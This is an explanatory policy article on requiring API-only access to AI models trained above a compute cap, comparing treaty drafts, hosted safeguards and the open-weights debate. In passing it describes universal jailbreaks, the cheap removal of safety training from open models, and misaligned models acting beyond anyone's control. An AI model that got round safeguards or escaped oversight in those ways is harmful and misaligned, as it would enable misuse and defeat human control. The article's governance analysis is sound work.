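# API-only access to AI models trained above a compute cap

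## What API-only access to a model above a compute cap means

API-only access means that people can use an AI model over the internet while the company that runs it keeps the model itself. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would set a compute cap, a limit on how much computation anyone may spend on training a new AI model. Some models above the limit would already exist when the cap took effect, and governments would have to decide what to do with them. One middle course is API-only access, which would let developers keep selling those models as a service on condition that they never give out copies.

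In a hypothetical case, a company trains Model M with 10^26 arithmetic operations, and soon afterwards governments agree on a cap of 10^25. Training Model M took ten times as much compute as the cap allows, but its developer broke no rule in making it.

### The vocabulary

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one calculation on numbers with a decimal point. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, training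 M would have taken the same 16 chips two centuries, or 10,000 of them about four months.

Training produces the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or sometimes trillions of learned numbers that determine what the model does with any input. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. A single request uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but all the requests to a popular service can together use many times the training compute. A cap on training compute does not limit the compute used for inference.

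Post-training is further training of a model after its first and largest run. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model a little more on examples of a particular task or style of behaviour. Distillation trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it picks up some of the stronger model's ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists fine-tuning, distillation and unusually heavy inference as ways to make a model more capable while using little of the training compute that a legal threshold counts.

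An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one piece of software sends requests to another. A customer's program sends text to the servers of the model's host, the company that holds the weights and runs the model. The model processes the text there and returns an answer, while the weights stay on the host's servers. Chatbot apps work the same way for people who don't write code, and the rule covers them too, so the name "API-only" is slightly misleading. The host can also add safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account.

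### Why a cap leaves M unsettled

A compute cap forbids starting or continuing a training run above a certain size. Published proposals set the limit anywhere from 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) to 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). Enforcement mostly means monitoring hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found much the same measures in all of them, namely inspectors in data centres, registers of chip locations, and tracking of new chips from the factory onwards. These measures would detect the training of a new model above the cap, but not an existing model that finished training before monitoring began and is now stored on a few disks.

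A model above the cap would not be the only one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an April 2025 estimate of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Developers have trained many large models since then, so the count is surely higher now.

There is some precedent for a limit that applies to things already built. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships and listed them by name. But a scrapped battleship is visibly gone and has no copies, whereas nobody can be sure that every copy of a model's file has been deleted.

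M's special status may also be temporary, because the cap counts operations when what people worry about is ability. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation, and Scher and colleagues put the saving at a factor of three each year. At that rate somebody could build M's equal inside the 10^25 cap a little over two years after M. (Their own draft would restrict research on algorithms for this reason. Under a cap without such restrictions, any rule about M has a short useful life.)

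### Five things governments could do with M

From strictest to loosest:

1. Delete it. The developer destroys every copy of the weights. An early treaty draft, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, amounts to this, since it bans possession of systems above its threshold along with their development and use. The trouble is proof. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges comprehensive deletion prohibitively difficult to verify.
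2. Seal it. The weights survive under guard and nobody runs them. Governments could reopen M if they later came to trust it, an option that deletion throws away. Inspectors would still have to rule out a hidden copy running somewhere, and for that they would need controls on any hardware able to run M, which *The Closing Window* considers much harder than policing training.
3. Allow research only. Approved people may study M, and nobody may sell it.
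4. Allow hosted use only. Anyone the host accepts may use M, and nobody outside the host may have the weights. This is the API-only rule.
5. Allow anything, including posting the weights on a public website.

Research access is hard to place in this order. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where an outside tester sends queries and sees only the answers, from white-box access, where the tester gets the weights, the design and the training data. Grey-box access lies between them and shows the tester some of the model's internal workings. A research-only rule with white-box access lets in very few people, but any of them might copy the weights. A hosted service may admit millions of people without giving any of them the weights. A government that worries most about copies could reasonably rank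 hosted use as stricter.

### What the API-only rule permits and forbids

Under the rule, M's developer may sell access to businesses, offer M to the public in an app, let its own staff use M without limit, and withdraw M at any time. It may not publish the weights, license them to a bank that prefers to run M in its own building, or give them to a friendly government or university.

Many developers let a large cloud company run their models, which puts a copy of the weights on another firm's machines. Under a strict reading, the API-only rule forbids this; under a looser one, every approved data centre counts as part of the host. A treaty would have to specify which reading applies. The rule more clearly allows fine-tuning through an API. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review written for governments, sets out levels of access from fully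 private models to fully open ones. It counts fine-tuning through an API among the closed forms, because the customer gets an altered model without receiving its weights. A treaty might still limit post-training of old models separately, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does.

API customers receive M's outputs and could collect enough of them to distil a smaller model. Whether that breaks the agreement depends on how the cap counts compute. Under Aguirre's method, a distilled model's training compute includes that of the model it was distilled from, so a model distilled from M would start at 10^26 FLOP and be illegal however little compute its own training used. Detecting it would be a separate problem.

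The permission for staff use probably deserves the most suspicion. *The Closing Window* warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone. If M can do this, its developer could use it continuously to develop better training methods while keeping the weights perfectly secure and complying with the API-only rule.

### Less risk than what?

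Whether the rule "cuts risk" depends on what would have happened to the model without it. The rule's benefit is the expected harm from the model under that alternative minus the expected harm under API-only access. This difference can be large, near zero or negative.

The rule looks best when compared with free release of the weights. Bengio and colleagues explain that after release nobody can recall the copies, users can strip out the safeguards by further training, and the developer can neither watch what people do with the model nor make them install a fix. A developer can publish a closed model at any time, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an open model cannot be closed again. Compared with release, the rule removes a good deal of risk, but how much depends on M's marginal risk, the harm it would add beyond what existing models and other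 technologies already make possible. If the public can already download a model as capable as M, releasing M adds little risk and keeping it hosted prevents little harm.

The benefit is far smaller when measured against present practice. Suppose M's developer already sells it through an API and keeps the weights private, as the companies with the strongest models generally do. Nothing changes for M on the day the rule takes effect. The developer loses only the option to publish the weights later, perhaps once M is out of date and no longer earns much. If the developer had already published the weights, the rule would come too late to have any effect. Scher and colleagues concede that stopping people from using today's open models isn't feasible, and their draft aims only to prevent large modifications to them.

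API-only access is riskier than deleting or sealing M, because a hosted M answers requests from strangers. Hosted and sealed models can both be stolen, since both still exist as files. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would hold against the most capable attackers. Deletion would also remove the risk of theft, if anyone could verify it. Because deletion is the less risky option, someone who defends API-only access over it has to argue that M is useful or that its deletion is hard to verify.

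### Misuse, and harm that the model does itself

Miotti's preamble names two sources of danger, "uncontrolled artificial intelligence systems" and "human misuse", and most of the literature makes roughly the same division. Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and M helps, for instance by writing the code for a cyberattack or explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Harmful action by the model means that M does damage nobody asked for. The usual explanation is misalignment, in which M uses its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intended. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also lists war between states and extreme concentration of power, which depend more on who owns M than on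 how everyone else accesses it.

The API-only rule mainly addresses misuse, because it lets the company hosting M refuse, monitor and cut off people who would misuse the model. It does less about harm that M causes on its own, since M can cause that harm from the host's servers. The rule still gives some protection against such harm, because a host that holds the only copy of M can switch it off.

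## The theoretical case for serving a model without releasing it

The fullest argument for hosting is *Structured Access* (2022), a chapter by Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford. The title refers to giving people controlled, arm's-length use of an AI system instead of copies of it. The main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept on its own servers and opened to approved customers. Shevlane was mostly advising developers to choose structured access. The API-only rule would make it compulsory for anyone who owns a model above the cap, such as M.

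### Shevlane's argument

Publishing a model's weights lets people use the model, but it also lets them copy the weights and pass them on. A developer that serves the model through an API can let people use it without giving them the weights.

Sharing only part of a model doesn't separate its good uses from its bad ones. Partial disclosure works for facts, so a government can reveal how many warheads it has without revealing anything else about them. But a model is closer to a set of instructions, and Shevlane sees no amount of instruction that allows the good uses and rules out the bad ones. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, which made it unusable on its own, but anyone who found a substitute for that code online had full use of the model.

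A host needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. A developer who publishes the weights loses both, because users can train the restrictions away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) restates the case for hosting the strongest models and cites an experiment in which researchers spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's open models.

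A host who keeps both sorts of control can do five things that a publisher can't:

1. Refuse. OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3 into generally safe ones (pulling keywords out of a passage), banned ones (spam) and a middle group that it judged case by case. A publisher can put similar rules in a licence, but enforcing them is another matter. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Meta's open models ended up in Chinese military use, which their licence prohibited.
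2. Limit. The host can set quotas, or offer more to some customers than to others. Shevlane's example is a developer who doesn't want its model to give medical diagnoses. It could try to strip medicine out of the training data, or it could simply turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis.
3. Watch. Every request passes through the host's servers, so the host can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account.
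4. Correct. A fix on the server reaches every user at once, whereas people who hold open weights can ignore one.
5. Withdraw. The host can cut off one customer, remove one capability or shut down the whole service.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan to prevent misuse, which combines training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting risky models to vetted users, and protecting the weights from theft. The first three measures depend on the fourth, because someone who steals the weights is in the same position as someone who downloaded an openly released model.

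Shevlane considered whether a developer could get these controls without a cloud service, by locking a copy that runs on the user's own machine. Researchers have tried several methods, including encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, and adding extra weights that ruin the model's performance if anybody changes them. Shevlane calls locking a local copy an uphill struggle, because the user owns the hardware and the developer can't see what happens on it. Local copies still make sense for a self-driving car, which can't count on an internet connection. In other cases Shevlane prefers the cloud, because it gives the user no file to attack.

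The chapter acknowledges that running such a service may cost more than a small laboratory can afford, and suggests a shared hub to host many groups' models. This is hardly an obstacle for M, because a company that could pay for 10^26 operations of training can also pay for servers.

Distillation is a bigger problem for the argument. Shevlane's main defence against it is a quota on queries, but a per-account quota does little to stop someone who opens a thousand accounts.

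### Keeping later choices open

The ability to withdraw access matters most when nobody knows yet how dangerous a model is. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, links this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects they can no longer reverse them. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights have "no undo button", but the developer of a hosted model can watch its effects first and then narrow or end access.

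A developer can have good reason to serve M without releasing its weights even if M is probably safe. Suppose the developer gives M a 10% chance of being seriously dangerous and expects a year of hosted use to settle the question. Waiting deprives the public of a year of open access if M is safe, while releasing M now puts dangerous weights into circulation permanently if it isn't. If the permanent loss is more than nine times as large as the temporary one, the developer should wait. This holds only if someone looks for problems during the year and the host would act on what they found. Otherwise, the delay deprives the public of access for no benefit.

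A developer that publishes a model's weights, unlike one that only serves the model, has to find every serious problem before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes this as the irreversibility dilemma of open weights, and concludes that it makes every step before release more important. Even careful testing has limits, because people modify the models they download. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation covers one particular model and provides little information about the versions other people make from it, which nobody has to test before use.

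The API-only rule keeps these choices open less well than a free decision to host would. A developer that hosts M by choice can publish the weights later if M proves harmless, but under the rule it can't unless the agreement includes a procedure for lifting the ban. Withdrawing M also becomes harder with time. *The Closing Window* classes society's growing dependence on AI among the developments that are difficult to reverse, and a government that wanted to switch M off after three years would face objections from businesses that had built products on it.

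### Training needs a data centre and running doesn't

Inspectors can enforce a compute cap because large training runs need a great deal of hardware, most of it in a few big data centres. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) to train, but only a few GPUs in a single cluster to run.

The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold the weights. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, they would cost about $400,000, and at full load they draw around nine kilowatts, about as much as three electric kettles. Inspectors who count chips would notice the 10,000 H100s that could train M in four months, but would have a much harder time finding thirteen.

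A country could therefore fully comply with a training cap and still contain any number of working copies of M, so *The Closing Window* puts the release of a dangerous model in its worst category, "almost impossible" to reverse. Sharing the weights with a small group is only slightly better, because authorities might step in before the weights spread further but would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

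In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI draw a more reassuring conclusion from the same hardware requirements. Serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they see the risk of misuse as concentrated among well-resourced actors. The two conclusions are compatible. A $400,000 hardware bill keeps out a lone amateur, unless they rent the chips by the hour for far less, but it would not deter a state or a successful criminal gang.

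The hardware argument is a strong case against releasing a model but a weaker case that hosting it is enough, because a stolen copy also runs on thirteen chips. The plan in *The Closing Window* lets people keep running existing models only on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If a model were, the paper calls for monitoring the developer's own inference and continued surveillance against theft, even if the developer had never released the model.

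### The case for open weights

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues give one of the main academic statements of the opposing case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that the benefits and risks of open models both arise because people can customise the models freely and nobody can monitor them well. The benefits they identify are innovation, competition, transparency and a wider spread of decision-making power. They find that research at the time was insufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

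If that is still true of M, nobody can say how much harm the API-only rule would prevent. But the finding dates from March 2024 and concerned much weaker models than those of 2026. Özcan and colleagues also object to treating a lack of known disasters as evidence of safety, since developers might learn only after releasing a model that it was dangerous. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) weighed much the same considerations and, in Toh and Jain's summary, recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable systems. It proposed staged release and gated access as ways to keep many of the benefits.

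Industry took up the argument in July 2026 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 initial signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, and Microsoft later put the number above 270. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes a ban. Anthropic, which didn't sign, says it doesn't want a ban on open weights either. Both camps have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models, and The Next Web quotes a critic who attributed Anthropic's reluctance to competition from open weights.

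Open models have some practical benefits. A hospital can run one on its own premises without sending patient data to anyone, and speakers of a language that the big companies neglect can adapt one to it. Under an API-only rule, people would lose these benefits only for models above the cap, such as M. They could still use the best open model that the agreement allows, and for many everyday purposes the difference between that model and M is probably small.

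#### Nobody watches the host

The host's five powers are all powers over users. The July letter, as posted by Microsoft (2026), warns that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The law firm Mishcon de Reya draws a similar lesson from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI models that the company was testing internally and no open weights.

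Shevlane replies that governments can regulate hosts, as they regulate shops that sell alcohol, and can require them to admit outside researchers. These measures would answer the objection, but a rule that only requires hosts to keep the weights private includes neither, so negotiators would have to add inspections to the agreement.

#### Power concentrates

Shevlane doubts that releasing models spreads power. Someone who downloads a model can use it but has no say in how others do. Employees can't use workplace surveillance software on their boss even if it is freely available, and making handcuffs widely available doesn't give everyone the power of arrest. Shevlane adds that a model's host could refuse to serve governments that want AI for political repression.

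This shows that open weights don't automatically equalise power, but it is much weaker evidence that hosts will use their own power well. A host can refuse to serve a repressive government, but that government could also pressure the host into refusing its opponents. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, argues that only open weights let activists fight authoritarianism.

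The objection is also stronger under a compute cap, which Shevlane wasn't discussing. In an ordinary market, a rival can train its own model and win customers from an expensive or high-handed host. The cap forbids anyone to match M by using as much compute, and the API-only rule forbids M's owner to release it. A few companies would be protected from new competitors until better algorithms let somebody match M within the cap.

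#### Researchers and defenders lose access

Some research on how models work internally needs the weights themselves, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. Outside testers can also imitate real attackers more closely when they have the same files and tools. As a remedy, Shevlane proposes remote analysis, in which researchers send their code to the host and get back the results. The host could also let them study versions saved at earlier stages of training, or issue special logins with deeper access. Shevlane described how much of a model's workings a host can expose without helping somebody steal it as an open research question. The host would also choose who investigates it, unless a neutral third party made those decisions, an option Shevlane suggests.

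The letter's signatories also argue that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that attackers could well gain the advantage. In biology, he fears that attackers with a sufficiently capable model might quickly weaponise a virus, while defence would take years even in the best case, as the American vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed did during the Covid pandemic. Hosts can also give defenders access to their models. The Next Web describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets organisations it has checked use its cyber models to hunt for security flaws while it keeps the weights to itself. Small defenders that no host has vetted would lose most from API-only access.

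### What surveyed experts thought

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on what leading AI developers should do. Of the 92 specialists invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied in April and May 2023, rating 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that developers "should strongly consider only deploying powerful models via" an API averaged 1.2, ranking 39th and falling below the overall average of 1.39. The other statements said "should" rather than "should strongly consider", and Schuett and colleagues suspect that the API statement would have scored lower with the firmer wording. A statement against open-sourcing powerful models without a demonstration of safety averaged 1.3, although 13.7% disagreed with it, one of the highest shares in the survey.

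The support was fairly mild and came from a group that leaned towards people who work on AI safety and governance. The respondents were also judging a company's voluntary practice in 2023, and no compute cap was involved.

In a later survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3% as a baseline and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if the strongest models had closed weights and defences against jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the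 added risk. The API-only rule includes only the closed weights, and the survey doesn't show how much they would reduce the risk on their own.

### An illustrative formula

As a rough calculation, suppose that releasing M's weights today would lead to U acts of misuse each month, or U × H over H months.

Now suppose the host keeps the weights, and its safeguards let through a share b of that misuse. Misuse is then b × U a month until somebody publishes an open model as capable as M, after L months. Anyone with bad intentions can then use the open model instead, so misuse rises to U a month for the remaining H − L months. The total is b × U × L + U × (H − L).

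Subtracting this from U × H leaves (1 − b) × U × L, the misuse that hosting avoided. As a share of the total under release, it is

(1 − b) × L / H

for any L up to H. If M's lead outlasts the period, the share is simply 1 − b.

With b = 0.2 and a period of 24 months, hosting avoids 20% of the misuse if the open equal arrives after 6 months, and 80% if it takes the full 24. The same period with other values gives:

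| Share let through (b) | L = 3 months | L = 6 months | L = 12 months | L = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

All these values of b are assumptions, but the table shows that perfect safeguards add little when a model's lead is short. At L = 6, cutting b from 0.2 to zero raises the avoided share from 20% to 25%, the same gain as six more weeks of lead with b still at 0.2.

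For a model above the cap, L depends partly on the cap. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a developer who obeys the cap needs about 25 months to match M. *The Closing Window* reports estimates as high as 60-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to just under 7 months. The two worked cases of 24 and 6 months are therefore close to the slow and fast ends of the published estimates. Both cases assume that nobody had published a model equal to M before the cap. The lead could be short, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that closed models are less than a year ahead of open ones on prominent benchmarks.

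L is the number of months left in M's lead when the rule takes effect. If M has a six-month lead and four months have already passed, L is 2 and the avoided share drops below 7%. Theft would also shorten the lead, at least for the thieves. The formula compares hosting M with releasing it, so if M's developer was going to host M anyway, the share avoided because of the rule is zero.

The assumption of a constant U is crude. If software companies use M to find and fix flaws in their products before an equally capable open model arrives, that model will do less damage than M would have done if released on the first day, so the formula understates the value of the delay. In biology, where Amodei expects defence to take years, a six-month head start would change much less.

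The weakest part of the formula is b, because it assumes that safeguards stop four attempts in five, each independently of the others. In practice, one person who finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a wide range of harmful requests, can post it, and it then works for everybody until the host blocks it. Suppose 1,000 people each want M's help with something harmful. If their attempts succeed or fail independently, about 200 get through, give or take a couple of dozen. If they all depend on the same jailbreak, there may be a 20% chance that all 1,000 get through and an 80% chance that none do. The average is still 200, but if the jailbreak works, the police, hospitals or security teams would face five times as many cases at once.

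Even the average is probably too optimistic, because people who want to do harm can wait until the safeguards are down. Suppose a new universal jailbreak appears every 50 days and the host needs 10 days to block it. The safeguards are then down a fifth of the time, so b is 0.2 if attempts are spread evenly over the year, but close to 1 for a misuser who waits for those ten days. The host can still block the jailbreak for every user at once, which no publisher of weights can do, but it can't take back the answers people saved before then.

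## Treaty drafts and model records: how much the rule would change

The saving above, (1 − b) × L / H, counts only if M's developer would otherwise have published the weights. That depends on how a treaty without an API-only rule would treat M, and on what developers already do with their weights for their own reasons.

### What the drafts do with models that already exist

Miotti's 2023 draft is the strictest. Article II obliges each government to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP, by civilians and the military, with no exception for systems that predate the treaty. Serving M over an API is a use, so it would be illegal, as would storing M. The treaty takes effect 60 days after a second country ratifies it (30 days after ratification for countries that join later), which gives M's developer a month or two to shut down the service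 and delete M. The treaty also commits its members to negotiate an agency that could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely, but M would have been deleted by then.

The draft does mention cutting off API access. It requires governments to prepare and rehearse plans for stopping a dangerous model from spreading, and Miotti gives withdrawing access to the model's API as an example of how to do this.

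*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the month before, recommends a cap at the same 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT", but asks governments to prohibit only the development of larger systems. Under that version, M's developer could go on selling M freely and indefinitely, whereas Miotti's Article II, with a few extra nouns, would require M to be destroyed.

Scher and colleagues also chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP, though Miotti's is probably about twice as large because Miotti counts 32-bit operations and they count 16-bit equivalents. Their draft would restrict M far less, because its cap applies to new training runs. The notes on chip monitoring describe running existing services such as ChatGPT as a legitimate use of AI chips, and the monitoring is partly meant to let this continue.

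Their reason is that inspectors can check that nobody is creating a new model much more easily than they can check that an old one isn't doing something dangerous. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues also didn't think existing models were obviously capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, because AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research.

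No article in this draft stops M's developer from publishing the weights a week after the agreement takes effect. The closest it comes to a rule about APIs is a suggestion, in the notes on chip production, that the coalition could bar non-member countries from using members' models through an API. That would limit who can be a customer but not who can hold the weights.

### The post-training limit

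Scher and colleagues restrict improvements to M. Under their definitions, any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, and Article IV bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and either side can refuse. Smaller runs need no approval.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model it released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the learned numbers) for each token. With 405 billion parameters, that is about 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the full run. A budget of 10^23 FLOP would allow training on another 41 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of one percent of the original run.

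The 10^23 FLOP limit on further training is plenty for teaching a model a company's product catalogue, but not enough for a major upgrade. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 about 4 × 10^24. Both figures are rounded, so the difference is uncertain, but it is probably at least several times the limit. If the agreement had been in force, DeepSeek could have kept V3 but could not have turned it into R1.

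Removing safeguards takes much less compute. A run of 10^22 FLOP occupies 16 H100 chips for about a week, or 2,800 chip-hours. Researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200, which would buy perhaps 100 chip-hours at about $2 an hour. Anyone with published weights could do the same without telling an inspector. The limit is reasonably effective at stopping people from making a published model more capable, but it doesn't stop them from removing its refusals.

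The reporting threshold also seems to apply to each run separately. Someone could do ten consecutive runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each on 16 H100s, reaching almost 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks without reporting any of them. The draft defines a training run broadly, so inspectors might treat the ten as one if they found out about them.

The draft lets the coalition's technical body test models that came out of declared training or post-training. Nobody had to declare the run that produced M, so on the plain wording the body could not test M until its developer trained it further. A developer approved for post-training must give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the final version. A strict API-only rule would forbid this, so negotiators who wanted both provisions would have to write an exception for inspectors.

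### When running the model is itself the danger

*The Closing Window* builds on the same regime. It permits inference on existing models partly because letting people keep the AI they already use makes a halt less costly and more politically acceptable. Its broad exception for "catastrophically dangerous" models covers any model that could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to develop such a model, or be modified into either.

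If the part about modification is read literally, hosting is irrelevant, because M's developer can always modify M. But the definition doesn't account for how many people can modify M, which matters a great deal. Under an API-only rule, one company can retrain M as it likes, whereas after publication anyone with enough chips can.

For a model that does meet the definition, the paper proposes either monitoring chips for prohibited work, such as weapons design or AI research, or checking that they run only approved models. Both would have to cover small clusters as well as big data centres. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues deliberately leaves clusters unmonitored up to the equivalent of 16 H100s. Thirteen H100s are enough to hold the largest open models, so a leaked copy of a model that size would fit on an unmonitored cluster.

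### Drafts with higher caps

According to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, both *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25. M, at 10^26, would need a licence but would not be banned. *A Narrow Path* also requires a licence for changes that increase a model's abilities, whatever compute they use.

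Both plans also limit processing speed, which could affect hosts directly. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence from 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and bans anything above 10^19, or about 10,000. *Keep the Future Human* sets both thresholds ten times higher. A host with many customers would need a licence under either plan, and the licence could easily include a condition that the weights never be released. Aguirre might well welcome that condition, since *Keep the Future Human* calls open release of very powerful systems an even worse plan than relying on a company's built-in safeguards. But Aguirre has little faith in safeguards either, because they do nothing about mass unemployment or concentration of power, which can result from uses the provider permits.

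Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) come closest to the API-only rule in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, with a hardware scheme they call model locking. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and only approved chips with a key from an oversight body could decrypt and run them. The scheme could require several governments to agree before anyone got a key. They cite an estimate that this is one to five years of research away. It would come too late for M, whose weights already exist on ordinary disks, and they acknowledge that it can't stop a laboratory from misusing its own model.

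Their cap is less definite than it looks in comparisons. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP, but the original text gives 10^25 as an example of a threshold from regulatory proposals, above which a developer faces closer scrutiny.

| Draft | Cap on training (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring from (FLOP) | What happens to Model M (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 | Nobody may own or use it |
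| *Taking control* | 10^24 | A lower line, not fixed | Over the cap, but the ban covers only development |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | May run; further training limited to 10^23 per run |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example | None | Over the line, which applies to training runs |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Under the cap; in the licensing band |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Under the cap; in the licensing band |

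None of these drafts has an API-only tier. Koopmanschap and Barten compared 34 categories of enforcement measure, and none covers custody of weights that already exist. Nearly all concern chips, data centres, training runs or the people involved. Adding an API-only rule would loosen the treatment of M in Miotti's draft and tighten it in the one by Scher and colleagues.

### How many models are over the line

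The height of the cap decides how many models the rule would cover and also how many of those it could still affect.

If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, an API-only rule would come too late for many models because their weights are already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above that line in mid-2025, and they expected that developers had already published the weights of many. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are open models above the line, as is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

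Of the 30 or so models above 10^25 FLOP in the April 2025 estimate, only a handful had open weights. Llama 3.1 405B is one, by Meta's account. Another is Nemotron-4 340B, which Nvidia trained on about 9 trillion tokens, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the rule of thumb.

The estimate was two models at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The models usually placed at that level in 2025, such as xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, were closed.

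These figures are approximate because few developers of closed models disclose their training compute, and Scher and colleagues had confident figures for only some of the models they plotted. The counts are also minimums, so today's totals could be higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, so a treaty that takes two more years to negotiate would have many more old models to deal with.

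A low cap would therefore cover many models, but the weights of many of them are already public. With a high cap, the rule would cover only a few models, nearly all with private weights that their developers mostly intend to keep private. The rule would make a difference for the models in between, whose developers still keep the weights private but might release them.

### What changes for developers that withhold weights

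The rule would change little for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already keep the weights of their strongest models private. Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model. Google publishes the weights of a smaller family called Gemma, but not those of its Gemini models. OpenAI has published the weights of some weaker models.

Under the rule, companies could never release the weights of old models trained above the cap. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2, about a year after launching it and after newer models had replaced it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of models, estimates that Grok 2 took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP and an API-only rule in force, xAI could not have released the weights of either model. This is probably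 the rule's clearest effect on a company that hosts its best models. Outside researchers would lose more than the company, because retired models are useful to study and a developer gives up little by releasing them.

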